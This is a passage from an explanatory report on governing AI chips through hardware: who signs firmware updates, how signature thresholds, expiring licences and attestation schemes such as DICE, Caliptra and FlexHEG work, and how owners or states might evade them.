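An update signer is a party whose signature a chip requires before it accepts new firmware or rules. The signers of a governance feature can:

- repair it, for example by correcting a licence check that rejects valid licences;
- tighten it, by lowering a limit or covering more kinds of computation;
- loosen it, by raising a limit or granting exceptions;
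- disable it, or disable the whole chip with a rule that no workload can satisfy.

Anyone who can repair a feature can usually remove it too. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for some updates than for others. Replacing the whole firmware might take a large majority of the signers, while a smaller majority could change a number in a settings file within a fixed range. This works for numbers because a chip can compare a new cap with the old one, but it doesn't work for code, since a repair and a hidden exemption both arrive as new programs.

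*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) considers a range of possible signers, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. An owner could sign a binding commitment that makes the chip apply certain rules for a fixed time and prove to others that it is doing so. Not even the owner could cancel it early. Two rival developers could each make such a commitment on condition that the other did the same, and renew it before it ran out. Neither developer would gain power over the other's chips, but one that wanted stricter rules could not make the other accept them.

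### Apple and the FBI

A government can put legal pressure on a company to use its signing key. After a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI could not unlock an iPhone that one of the attackers had used. iPhones run only software that Apple has signed. In February 2016, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ordered Apple to help (*Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*, 2016). The FBI wanted to try passcodes electronically, without the phone erasing its data or adding delays between attempts. Apple could comply by supplying a signed software file that would run only on that phone.

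Apple refused to write the software, and its *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) compared it to "a master key, capable of opening hundreds of millions of locks". The U.S. government (2016) replied in a court brief that the software would contain the phone's unique identifier, and that changing the identifier would invalidate Apple's signature. Apple had estimated that six to ten employees could write the software in two to four weeks. In a footnote, the government raised the alternative of Apple handing over its source code and signing key so that the FBI could write the software itself.

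The government moved to compel Apple to comply, and Apple asked the court to cancel the order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The dispute ended before the court ruled. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) records that on 28 March the government told the court it no longer needed Apple's help, because the FBI had obtained a way into the phone from an outside party.

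The two sides were partly arguing about different risks. Apple's signature could confine the file to one phone, but it couldn't stop the government from using the same legal argument for the next phone. A court could similarly order a chip manufacturer to sign firmware that lacks a licence check, for one chip or for a whole product line.

The case is also an argument for hardwiring. The government relied partly on Apple's "exclusive control" over the software that iPhones can run. A manufacturer that cannot change a feature after sale has no such control over it, so a court could not make the manufacturer change it by signing an update. If a feature has to be updatable, several parties can be required to sign each update. A court order to one of them is then not enough to change the feature, unless the same courts have power over the others.

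### How a chip counts signatures

Under a *k* of *n* rule, a chip accepts an update if at least *k* of its *n* authorised signers have signed it. Petrie and Aarne give a short algorithm for this:

1. The chip computes the hash of the update.
2. It takes the first signature and looks up the supposed signer in its list of authorised signers. If the name is missing, it skips the signature.
3. It also skips the signature if it has already counted that signer, so nobody can reach the threshold by signing several times.
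4. It checks the signature with the signer's public key. If the signature is valid, the count rises by one.
5. It repeats these steps with the next signature. Once the count reaches *k*, it accepts the update. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the update.

Every signature has to match the same hash, so nobody can combine approvals of different files. *Governable AI* (2025) proposes a similar rule for people, requiring signatures from any *M* of *N* authorised individuals, and suggests using it for decisions such as parliamentary majority votes.

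Since updates can also change the list of signers, three signers under a three-of-five rule could delete the other two and keep control permanently. A designer could prevent this by requiring all five signatures for changes to the list.

The table compares four ways of assigning the power to sign.

| Who signs | Who can loosen or remove a rule | Who can block a repair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
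| The manufacturer | The manufacturer, perhaps under a court order | The manufacturer | It has a commercial interest in the rules |
| One government | That government | That government | Foreign owners depend on a state they may not trust |
| All of *n* approvers | All of them together | Any one of them | Changes are slow and often fail |
| Any *k* of *n* signers | Any *k* of them | Any *n* − *k* + 1 of them | A majority can turn the rules against a minority |

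For international agreements, Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimous approval by a small group of major states or blocs. The factory would install the approvers' public keys during assembly. Each approver would have a veto, so no group could use the rules against another member. However, the approver most willing to accept risk would limit how strict the rules could be, and a larger group would probably include a more risk-tolerant member. Agreement would also take longer, which matters when AI is developing quickly. Smaller states could share one approver, which would give them a reason to join.

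With a *k* of *n* rule, the other signers could work together against one state. For example, Aarne and Petrie describe rules that slow a type of chip or model used mainly in that state, perhaps to force it to share its technology. They write that a state needs *n* − *k* votes to protect itself, but the correct number is one higher. If seven of ten votes can pass an update, a state needs four votes to block it, because if it had only three, the other seven could still approve the update.

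Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes for a veto, which would make the system similar to one that requires unanimous approval. But some states might want a majority to be able to restrain a country that was becoming too powerful. They might accept the risk of being restrained themselves if they could not predict which country that would be.

### An example with five signers

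Suppose that five signers act independently. Each has a 5% chance of compromise, meaning that someone steals its key or forces it to sign a harmful update. Each also has a 20% chance of refusing an update that the chips need. Under a three-of-five rule, a harmful update passes if at least three signers are compromised:

10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5 ≈ 0.12%

A needed update fails if at least three signers refuse:

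10 × 0.2^3 × 0.8^2 + 5 × 0.2^4 × 0.8 + 0.2^5 ≈ 5.8%

The same method gives the results for other thresholds.

| Signatures required | Harmful update passes | Needed update fails |
|---|---|---|
| One signer alone | 5% | 20% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.03% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 26% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 67% |

Requiring approval from three of five signers is much better than relying on one signer. It carries about a fortieth of the misuse risk and blocks less than a third as many needed updates. Requiring all five makes misuse extremely unlikely but blocks two out of three needed updates. Rival states might still choose unanimity if they feared an unwelcome rule more than an outdated one.

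The result depends heavily on the type of update. States may often disagree about a stricter limit but have little reason to refuse a simple security repair. If each signer had only a 2% chance of refusing, unanimous approval would fail in

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

of cases.

### Signers that fail together

Signers are rarely as independent as they are in this example. Cryptocurrency companies have used multiple signatures for years, and two large thefts show how several signers can fail at once.

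Ronin, a network that carried payments for the online game Axie Infinity, required approval from five of nine validators, the computers that check its transactions. In March 2022, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*, an attacker used stolen keys to take 173,600 units of the cryptocurrency ether and 25.5 million of USDC, a token tied to the dollar. Four of the five keys belonged to Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, so an attacker who got into Sky Mavis needed only one more. The fifth belonged to an organisation associated with the game, Fortune (2022) reported.

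Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five validators because some were failing to keep up with the network, according to company answers that ChainCatcher reproduced. After the theft, it decided to require eight. That makes theft harder, but it also lets two stuck validators block every withdrawal, whereas under the old rule it would have taken five.

In February 2025 thieves took $1.46 billion of ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. Several employees had to sign each transfer, but they all signed through the same outside platform. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how the attackers tricked one of the platform's developers and eventually altered the platform's interface. The employees then approved malicious transfers that looked genuine to them, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. More signers would have added little protection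 if they had trusted the same interface.

Signers of chip firmware could make the same mistake if they all relied on one company to build the file and describe its contents. To avoid this, each signer could review the source code, build the firmware on its own machines and compare the hashes before signing.

Suppose the five signers in the example also face a 1% chance of one event compromising them all. The risk of misuse under a three-of-five rule then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. The risk under unanimous approval rises to about 1%, more than 30,000 times its original level. Requiring more than three signatures now hardly reduces misuse but still causes many more blockages.

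Alliances among signers can have a similar effect. If three of the five signers always acted together and were compromised together, the three-of-five rule would give the same 5% misuse and 20% blockage as a single signer. The number of independent organisations therefore matters more than the number of keys.

### When voluntary updates are enough

Once the signers approve new rules, someone has to install them on each chip. Petrie and Aarne think owners can do this voluntarily if the chips only report how they were used, because each report states which rules it covers. A regulator can reject a report based on old rules. Voluntary updates are not enough if the chips have to enforce the rules, because an owner who dislikes a new restriction can keep the old firmware.

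States could instead require chips to report their firmware version and threaten to retaliate against anyone who falls behind. Aarne and Petrie point out two weaknesses. If a chip allows rollback, its owner can report the new version, return to the old one and break the rules. If it prevents rollback, a state can secretly delay installing the update until other states have installed it, and for a time it would be the only one able to break the new rules.

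Despite these problems, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable than one that chips enforce. Their model has two rival powers, each deciding whether to keep to an agreement or break it and race to develop AI. Let *W* be the value of winning the race compared with keeping the agreement, *d* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first side to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither side gains by cheating if:

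*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, cheating does not pay as long as:

*p* < 1 / (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 74%

The agreement's stability therefore depends on how large a lead the cheater can gain. Under a reporting agreement, the other side can drop its restrictions as soon as it discovers the cheating. If chips enforce the rules, the other side first has to find a way around the restrictions on its own chips, which the cheater has already done.

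The model is very simple and assumes that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Enforcement also prevents a state from abandoning the rules overnight. The state would have to defeat the restrictions or make new chips without them, which would give other states time to respond.

### Updates that expire

One way to make owners install new rules is to give each update a limited lifetime. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, the lifetime might be three months, measured by a clock inside the device. If the owner hasn't installed a newer version by then, the chip locks down or returns to a baseline ruleset, a small set of computations it always permits.

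Each update specifies its own lifetime, so the signers can change it from one update to the next. They might start with one month, while faults are most likely, and lengthen it once the firmware has proved reliable. They could shorten it again if AI developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

Another way is to require a regularly renewed licence that specifies a minimum firmware version. FlexHEG's guarantee processor would stop the AI chip if it had run for too long without a licence, or if its firmware was older than the latest licence allowed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that regulators could make each renewal depend on reports about a chip's activity or location.

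A firmware expiry date affects every chip running that version, whereas a licence can apply to a single chip. Individual licences are useful if a government says that some of its chips are missing. Other states might suspect that it had moved them to a secret data centre, but they would have less to fear if nobody renewed those chips' licences. However, licensing chips individually also allows an issuer to treat owners differently.

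Under either system, owners can ignore a new rule until their current permission runs out. If licences last three months, an owner who renews just before the rule changes can follow the old rule for three more months. An owner with four unused monthly licences could delay complying for four months, so issuers should not supply many licences in advance.

Shorter licences reduce this delay but create more opportunities for something to go wrong. Suppose that each renewal has a 1% chance of arriving late. Over five years, a chip with quarterly licences needs 20 renewals, and one with monthly licences needs 60. The chance of at least one interruption is:

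1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18% for quarterly licences

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45% for monthly licences

Sending each licence two weeks early would leave time to fix most problems, but owners could then keep old rules for up to two weeks longer.

Operators can carry licences to isolated chips on a storage device. They could also use a data diode, which physically allows data to travel in only one direction, so no information could leave by the same route. A diode would not work for Petrie's hardwired design, which has to send out nonces first.

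The chip also needs a reliable way to measure time. Petrie and Aarne suggest either a secure clock or a count of the chip's cycles. A cycle count stops when the chip is idle, so an owner could save permitted use for later. For example, a licence with enough cycles for 90 days of continuous work would last 180 days on a chip that ran half the time. Regulators could ask for usage reports to detect this.

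Expiry dates limit how long a state can delay installing an update, but they don't remove the advantage of waiting. The signers could remove it by having the new rules take effect on the date the old version expires. States that installed the update early would then lose nothing, because the stricter rules would start everywhere at the same time.

### When the signers cannot agree

If every update expires, a failed negotiation could shut down all the chips. Any approver could then refuse to sign until it received concessions. Aarne and Petrie consider this especially dangerous if one state has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. That state could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign the next update, while its own continued to work.

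They therefore propose letting a smaller number of approvers extend the life of the current version. The old rules would stay in force during negotiations. An extension would also help if the new update turned out to be faulty, since chips that had not installed it could keep using the old firmware.

But extensions can also help a state evade new rules. Suppose all approvers agree to a stricter update, and one then secretly signs an extension of the old version for some of its own data centres. Those chips cannot detect that a newer update exists, so they accept the extension and keep running under the old rules.

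Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder but also makes it easier to hold the system hostage. With three approvers, the possibilities are:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can secretly keep the old rules | Who can shut down the chips by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any one approver | Only all three together |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Only all three together | Any one approver |

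If *e* of *n* approvers can sign an extension, it takes *e* of them to secretly keep the old rules in force and *n* − *e* + 1 to cause a shutdown. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so for a group of a given size, making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier. A larger group can make both harder. With nine approvers and a threshold of five, either kind of abuse requires five approvers, although a group of nine would also find it harder to agree on new rules.

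As technical remedies, Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report their firmware version to other states and refuse to return to an older one after an update. Inspectors would then notice known chips that were still using an extended version, but not chips that a state claimed to have lost.

The other remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs. The processor would not sign two conflicting updates or extensions. The details still need research, and backups would be especially difficult. An approver needs a spare copy of its key in case the processor fails, but two processors with the same key could sign conflicting files unless they shared a record. For a similar reason, Petrie and Aarne think that proving a party had *not* signed something would probably require evidence from every device that held its key.

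Some people might want to keep the veto. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge the view that AI development affects all of humanity and should continue only with the consent of every major power. The veto would be more practical if it applied only to chips for research and development. Chips that run existing AI models, including those in critical systems, could then keep working during a dispute.

### The owners' objection

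An expiry date on a chip's licence lets someone other than the owner disable the chip by not renewing the licence. Petrie and colleagues accept this, and call a licence for general use of a chip "effectively a remote off-switch". A government could use this switch for sanctions or to put pressure on a foreign company. Using it would be easier than what the FBI asked of Apple, because the signer would not have to write any software. Ansari lists concerns about sovereignty among the main threats to governance based on computing hardware.

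One reply is to let several governments issue licences and have the chip accept one from any of them. The chip would then stop only if all of them refused, which happens 0.03% of the time in the five-signer example. But there is a 23% chance that at least one signer is compromised and could license a smuggled chip. The protection against a shutdown is also weaker if the governments coordinate their sanctions.

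Petrie and colleagues also suggest requiring licences from all or a majority of the governments. This prevents one government from licensing dangerous work alone, but makes it easier to stop an owner's chips. If all five governments must sign, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing.

Owners have less reason to worry about a common expiry date than about individual licences. A government that refuses to renew a common ruleset also disables its own chips, which discourages it from using expiry against one company. It can refuse to renew one company's licence without affecting its own chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could prove which licences they had issued, although it is harder to prove that they had issued no others.

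Baseline rulesets would let owners continue some work without a licence. States could also limit the system to specialised AI chips, leaving out phones and personal computers. They could pass laws or constitutional amendments against using the system for other purposes, but these would reassure only owners who trusted the states involved.

Aarne and Petrie also argue that governments would adopt such a system only if they considered AI about as dangerous as nuclear technology. In that case they would probably impose some control anyway, and FlexHEG could make it more private and give more countries a say. This is a reasonable answer to owners who already expect strict controls, but it is less convincing for a company in a country with no signing key, because that company would depend on foreign governments to keep its chips running.

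Longer licence lifetimes would give owners more protection. If a licence has 60 days left, the owner has 60 days to negotiate, go to court or move essential work to other machines. But a thief could also use a stolen chip for those 60 days, and a new safety rule might take just as long to reach every chip.

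## Proving which firmware a chip is running

Two AI chips of the same model have the same circuits, but one may run firmware with a licence check while the other runs an older release without it. The owner can also change a chip's firmware later. A regulator who relies on updatable rules therefore has to find out which version each chip is running without depending on the owner's word.

Hardwired features largely avoid this problem. Chips made from the same masks behave the same way, so inspectors can examine a few and apply the result to the rest. In Petrie's hardwired design, the licence issuer never needs to know a firmware version, because the security blocks run no firmware. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the factory built the intended circuits, and Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an open research problem. But after that check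 the circuits stay the same, unlike firmware, which can change at any restart.

### Blocking code and recording it

Secure boot blocks unsigned firmware but does not show an outsider which valid release the chip accepted. Measured boot provides this evidence by having the device hash each piece of code before running it and store the hash, called a measurement, where later code cannot erase it. Measured boot does not block any code, so a chip with only measured boot would still run malicious firmware, though it would record the firmware's hash.

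Devices usually keep measurements in special registers that firmware cannot overwrite. It can only extend them:

new value = *H*(old value ‖ measurement)

The sign ‖ means the device joins the two values end to end before hashing them. If a register starts at 0 and the chip loads two programs with measurements *a* and *b*, the register ends at *H*(*H*(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*). The final value depends on both programs and their order. A malicious third program can extend the register again but has no practical way to return it to an earlier value.

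The register holds only one short number, so the device also keeps a log of what it loaded. A verifier (whoever checks the evidence) repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the register. The log needs no protection because if someone has altered it, the two values will differ.

The owner could still send the verifier an invented register value. To prevent this, the device has to sign the value with a key that the owner doesn't have. Malicious firmware must not be able to use that key either, or it could sign a false report.

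### How DICE ties a key to the code

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) gives each layer of firmware its own key, which depends on the hashes of that layer and every measured layer before it. The first five steps below follow Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), an industry standard:

1. The manufacturer gives each device a unique device secret, a random number that normally only DICE can read.
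2. When the device resets, DICE computes the hash of the first layer of firmware, *H*(layer 1).
3. It derives a new secret, *S*₁ = HMAC(device secret, *H*(layer 1)). HMAC is a function that mixes a secret with a message. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the device secret from the result.
4. DICE blocks access to the device secret until the next reset and erases any copies from memory.
5. It passes *S*₁ to layer 1 and starts that layer.
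6. Layer 1 repeats the process for the next layer, with *S*₂ = HMAC(*S*₁, *H*(layer 2)). It must erase its own secret before it hands over control, as Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification* explains.

Each secret is the seed for a pair of signing keys. The same seed always produces the same pair, so the device can recreate its keys each time it starts instead of storing them. The earlier layer signs a certificate containing the next layer's public key and hash. A verifier starts with a public key it already trusts, usually the manufacturer's, and follows the certificates up to the firmware now running.

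If someone replaces layer 1 with malicious code, that code receives a different secret and cannot sign as the original. If a bug in layer 1 leaks its secret, the corrected release has a different hash and therefore receives a new secret, so verifiers can stop accepting signatures based on the old one.

DICE does not measure itself. The standard lets manufacturers either fix DICE permanently or keep the ability to update it, but an update normally leaves the derived secrets unchanged. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that such updates "must be inherently trusted". A manufacturer under a court order, or a thief with the manufacturer's signing key, could install a version of DICE that measured firmware falsely, and later reports would look the same as before. This is a strong reason to hardwire the part of a chip that takes the first measurement, even if everything after it is updatable.

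### A two-layer example

Small numbers show how a change spreads. Suppose that a device's secret is 52. Instead of HMAC, it multiplies its current secret by the hash of the next layer, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. The hashes are 17 for layer 1 and 30 for layer 2:

52 × 17 = 884, remainder 76

76 × 30 = 2,280, remainder 58

Someone then changes one byte of layer 1, and its hash becomes 65. Layer 2 is the same as before:

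52 × 65 = 3,380, remainder 47

47 × 30 = 1,410, remainder 97

If layer 2 changes instead and its hash becomes 88, only the last secret changes: 76 × 88 = 6,688, which leaves a remainder of 22.

| Firmware | Device secret | Layer 1 secret | Layer 2 secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52 | 76 | 58 |
| One byte changed in layer 1 | 52 | 47 | 97 |
| One byte changed in layer 2 | 52 | 76 | 22 |

The device also derives a base identity key from the value 52 alone. That key is the same in all three rows, so a verifier can recognise the device whatever firmware it runs. After the change to layer 1, the new certificate contains the hash 65, which is not on the verifier's list. The owner may have kept the old certificate with the hash 17, but signing with the matching key requires the secret 76, and the altered firmware receives only 47.

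Anyone could reverse this toy calculation and work out the 52. Real devices prevent that by using HMAC and much longer secrets. Caliptra, for example, stores a 512-bit seed.

### Caliptra's chain of keys

Caliptra, the open-source security block for data-centre chips, uses DICE in this way. Its partners Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD released the circuit design for version 2.1 in October 2025, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025). The fixed part is the ROM code and the circuits that handle keys. A small first stage and the larger runtime firmware run on top of it, and both can be updated.

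The manufacturer stores the seed in fuses in encrypted form. When the chip powers on, Caliptra's hardware decrypts it and derives the first identity, and then erases the decrypted copy. CHIPS Alliance specifies five levels of keys:

| Key | What it depends on | Who or what certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial device identity | The device secret | The manufacturer, at the factory |
| Local device identity | Also random bits that the owner may burn into fuses | The initial identity key |
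| First-stage key | Also the first-stage code and security settings | The local identity key |
| Runtime key | Also the runtime firmware | The first-stage key |
| Leaf keys, which sign reports | Also the recorded measurements of other firmware on the chip | The runtime key |

Besides hashes of code, the certificate for the first-stage key states the firmware's security version and the minimum version set in the fuses. If these are 6 and 5, the owner could still go back to version 5, so the verifier can reject the report until the minimum reaches 6. The certificate also states whether debugging is locked and whether rollback protection is disabled.

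Under the specification, the version counter must allow at least 64 steps, and manufacturers are expected to use it sparingly. A manufacturer that raised a 64-step counter ten times a year would exhaust it in just over six years.

Caliptra requires both the manufacturer and the chip's owner, usually a cloud company, to sign firmware. The owner's signature protects it from updates it has not approved. Under a licensing scheme, this requirement would also let an owner block a stricter firmware release, unless the scheme made updates compulsory. Caliptra includes a hash of the owner's keys in the first-stage certificate, so a verifier can at least check whose approval the chip requires.

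Keys that change with every release could lock a chip out of its own stored data. Caliptra therefore also has a "key ladder", in which each security version has a key and the older keys follow from the newer ones:

*K*₅ = *F*(*K*₆), *K*₄ = *F*(*K*₅)

*F* is another one-way function. Firmware at version 6 receives *K*₆ and can compute *K*₅ to read older data, but firmware at version 5 cannot compute *K*₆. If a licence check encrypted its records with these keys, a repaired release could read the old records, but the flawed release could not read the new ones. An owner could still restore an older copy of the records.

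### Measuring the rest of the chip

Caliptra is only a small part of an AI chip, and most governance firmware would probably run elsewhere. Version 2 can cover that code in two ways. In passive mode, the chip's boot code controls what is loaded and sends Caliptra the measurements. In subsystem mode, Caliptra also checks and authorises the other firmware, so it provides secure boot for the whole chip.

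Passive mode depends on every piece of firmware in the chain, because each one measures the next before starting it. Malicious firmware therefore cannot erase its own measurement, but it can submit false ones for whatever it loads afterwards. The specification lists false measurements from the rest of the chain in its table of threats but gives no mitigation for them. It does address missing measurements. Caliptra's ROM can store up to eight measurements before the runtime firmware starts, and if the chip needs more, it must disable attestation until the next full restart.

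Caliptra can also replace its own firmware without a restart, which makes the current version an incomplete record. Suppose that release B has a serious flaw. One chip moves from A to C, and another moves from A to B to C. Both now run C, but B may have altered data that C still uses. Caliptra therefore keeps one register for the current firmware and another for every version since power-on:

A to C: *H*(*H*(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *c*)

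A to B to C: *H*(*H*(*H*(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*) ‖ *c*)

A verifier can tell the two chips apart and reject the second until it restarts. Release B could have changed other measurements in memory, but it could not have changed the register that shows it ran.

The cumulative record resets at every full restart. An owner could run an unapproved release for a week, restart with the approved one and send a report that shows no trace of the unapproved release. The record protects against anything flawed firmware leaves behind, but a regulator who wants a history has to collect reports regularly.

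### What NVIDIA's GPUs report

NVIDIA has its own attestation service for its GPUs. NVIDIA lists six kinds of information that a verifier checks:

- fixed hardware settings;
- the firmware and VBIOS, the card's start-up firmware;
- the state of the hardware after start-up;
- settings and states that can change while the GPU runs;
- microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU;
- proprietary data structures that NVIDIA has signed.

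NVIDIA creates the reference values when it builds each driver and VBIOS release, signs them, and publishes them through a cloud service. The verifier compares the GPU's measurements with these values and checks with another NVIDIA service whether the signing certificate is still valid.

A user of NVIDIA's developer forum outlined the exchange for the Hopper generation in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. The verifier generates a nonce and requests a report through the driver. A processor on the GPU signs the measurements. The verifier then checks the GPU's certificates, the report's signature and finally the measurements. The user could not tell from the published information exactly what some of the measurements covered.

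The comparison can take place in NVIDIA's cloud or on a local machine. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the cloud service. The service runs in a protected environment and, according to NVIDIA, returns a signed result that other software can check. It collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, which NVIDIA promises to delete when it no longer needs them. A government might object to sending a list of the chips in its data centres to a foreign company.

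Other companies can run the comparison but still depend on NVIDIA. For example, Intel offers a verification service with a local option for NVIDIA GPUs. This avoids sending each report to NVIDIA for a decision, but the reference values and certificate status still come from NVIDIA. A regulator could also run a local verifier, but it should not accept a result from a verifier on the owner's computer, since the owner could change its software.

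In its introduction to the service, NVIDIA says the purpose is to show customers that a GPU is "genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware". This suits a cloud customer, who can keep sensitive data off the machine until the check succeeds. A regulator needs to know whether the firmware contains a particular rule, but NVIDIA's reference values identify releases without showing what they do. The regulator would need its own list of acceptable hashes, based on a review of the source code.

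A regulator also has less to withhold than a cloud customer. A GPU that has no licence check can still run its owner's programs after failing attestation. The regulator could then impose fines or refuse future chip sales.

### Genuine reports about faulty firmware

A valid report identifies code by its hash, but it doesn't show whether the code is flawed. If NVIDIA's mining limiter had used attestation, a card running the driver that NVIDIA released by mistake in 2021 could still have sent a valid report, because the driver was genuine.

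Before adding a release to its list, a regulator could review it as careful update signers do, though Petrie and Aarne expect such reviews to be harder for firmware on a proprietary chip than for a dedicated, open processor. The regulator would also have to remove a release when someone found a flaw in it. If it waited for all owners to install the repair first, chips with the flaw would keep passing verification.

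Attestation covers only part of the software on a chip. Baker and colleagues consider it an open problem to verify which workload ran, and where its model and data were, even when an outsider can verify the system software. A firmware report can show that an approved compute meter was installed, but not whether the computation trained a prohibited model, unless the firmware can recognise one. It also provides no information about chips that never report.

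### Reports that go out of date

A nonce proves that the device signed its report after the verifier asked for it. The owner can still load different firmware a minute later. Rollback protection narrows the choice to releases at or above the minimum version, but some of these may have weaker rules.

Random checks make switching risky. Suppose an owner runs unapproved firmware 10% of the time, and the regulator sends each chip one nonce a day at an unpredictable moment. The chip has to answer before it could restart with approved firmware, and a missing answer counts as a failure. The chance of catching a given chip within 30 days is:

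1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

With one check a month, the chance after a year would be only 1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72%. Daily checks need a reliable connection, so they would suit ordinary data centres better than isolated ones.

### When the measuring code is wrong

In August 2026, Caliptra's developers disclosed a flaw in the fixed ROM code of versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), the ROM code did not properly check one of its inputs, and firmware could change between verification and loading. The chip would then run the altered code while still reporting the hash of the approved version. An attacker first had to compromise other firmware on the chip, and the developers rated the flaw medium severity.

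Under a licensing scheme, this kind of flaw could be more serious than its rating, because an owner could evade a rule and still pass every remote check. The manufacturer cannot fix the ROM code on existing chips, but it can try to protect the other firmware that an attacker would have to compromise first.

Two months earlier, the developers had disclosed a flaw in Caliptra's replaceable runtime firmware. OSV's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) describes an incorrect check that let other firmware skip verification during an update done without a restart. The manufacturer can fix this flaw on chips already in use. The repaired firmware also has a new hash and a new key, so a verifier can tell which chips have installed it.

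### Stolen secrets

Anyone who extracts a chip's device secret can run the whole chain of calculations on another computer, insert the hash of any approved firmware, and produce a valid report, whatever the chip is running. No update can fix this, because Caliptra's initial identity lasts for the life of the chip. A leaked secret from a later layer is less serious, because new firmware replaces that secret.

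Caliptra lets owners add random bits to their chips' identity, in case someone stole the secret before delivery. This doesn't help a regulator who suspects the owner, because an owner able to read the secret from the fuses could probably read the added bits too. A conference programme for October 2026 lists a talk by Microsoft engineers on a way to refresh Caliptra's identity keys (CHIPS Alliance, 2026).

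The Caliptra specification prioritizes preventing attacks that extract the secret and leave the chip working. If extraction destroys the chip, the owner loses the computing power it wanted to free from the rules. The owner could install an unregistered chip and have another computer use the secret to respond as the destroyed one, but it would then need two chips for every one it runs unrestricted. Caliptra's designers want the fuses to be so hard to read that an attacker has to destroy the chip, but the physical protection depends on the company that builds Caliptra into its product.

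Confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever operates the server, relies on attestation in the same way. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers defeated the memory protection in Intel's and AMD's versions and in some cases recovered keys used for attestation. Both companies replied that their products were not designed to resist such attacks. A customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings may accept this, but a regulator has to plan for an owner who can open the server at any time.

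## A small fixed core that runs updatable rules

A chip maker can combine hardwiring and firmware in one governance feature by fixing the parts that decide what may change and leaving the rest open to updates. FlexHEG is a detailed design of this kind. The idea came from David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. His talk *flexHEG* sets out what authorities and chip owners each need from the design. Authorities must be able to trust that an owner cannot run forbidden computations, even with covert help from a foreign government. Owners must be able to trust that the device will never spy on them, whatever firmware it later receives. Updatable firmware cannot guarantee this on its own, because a later update could remove the protection.

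### How FlexHEG is built

A guarantee processor beside the AI chip checks how the owner uses the chip. In the most robust version, Petrie and Aarne add an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through when entering or leaving the AI chip. The guarantee processor can then read or block this traffic without relying on the AI chip's reports. It can also encrypt outgoing data for particular chips to control which chips work together.

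The cost of encryption depends on where the interlock sits. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can exchange 900 GB/s with other chips over its fastest links, counting both directions, and perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers. Encrypting all of that traffic would take work equal to

900 × 10^9 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4%

of the chip's capacity. The same calculation gives about 0.5% for its connection to the wider network and 11% for its memory. Dedicated circuits could do this work, but designers would have to make them faster as AI chips improved.

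Petrie and Aarne think outside developers should start with the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Some operators already replace this part with their own. However, data on the fast links inside a rack does not pass through the controller, so a design based on it would have to treat all the chips on those links as one unit.

A secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. A conductive mesh in the walls changes its electrical properties if someone cuts or drills through it. The device can respond by erasing its keys or destroying the AI chip, for example with a burst of high voltage from charged capacitors. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger it remotely.

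The enclosure is probably the hardest part to build. It has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and technicians should not be able to open it for repairs. But hardware fails often in large clusters. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Designers could seal spare chips inside, but a larger enclosure has more surface to attack. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard for cryptographic hardware. They think states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

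The checks themselves are programs, which the approved signers can update. In one approach, developers declare each operation in their workload, and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample to see whether the results match. Suppose it has the power of one of the 192 main processing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip and repeats one result in 192. A developer who falsified 1,000 results would escape detection with a probability of

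(191/192)^1000 ≈ 0.5%

but one who falsified only ten would escape about 95% of the time.

Another approach uses a classifier, a program that infers what kind of work a chip is doing from its power use, memory and network traffic. It can mistake permitted work for forbidden work, and an evader can adjust a forbidden workload until it passes. Updates can help catch past evasion, because if the device keeps its old logs, the signers can later run a better classifier on them.

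### Counting operations across many chips

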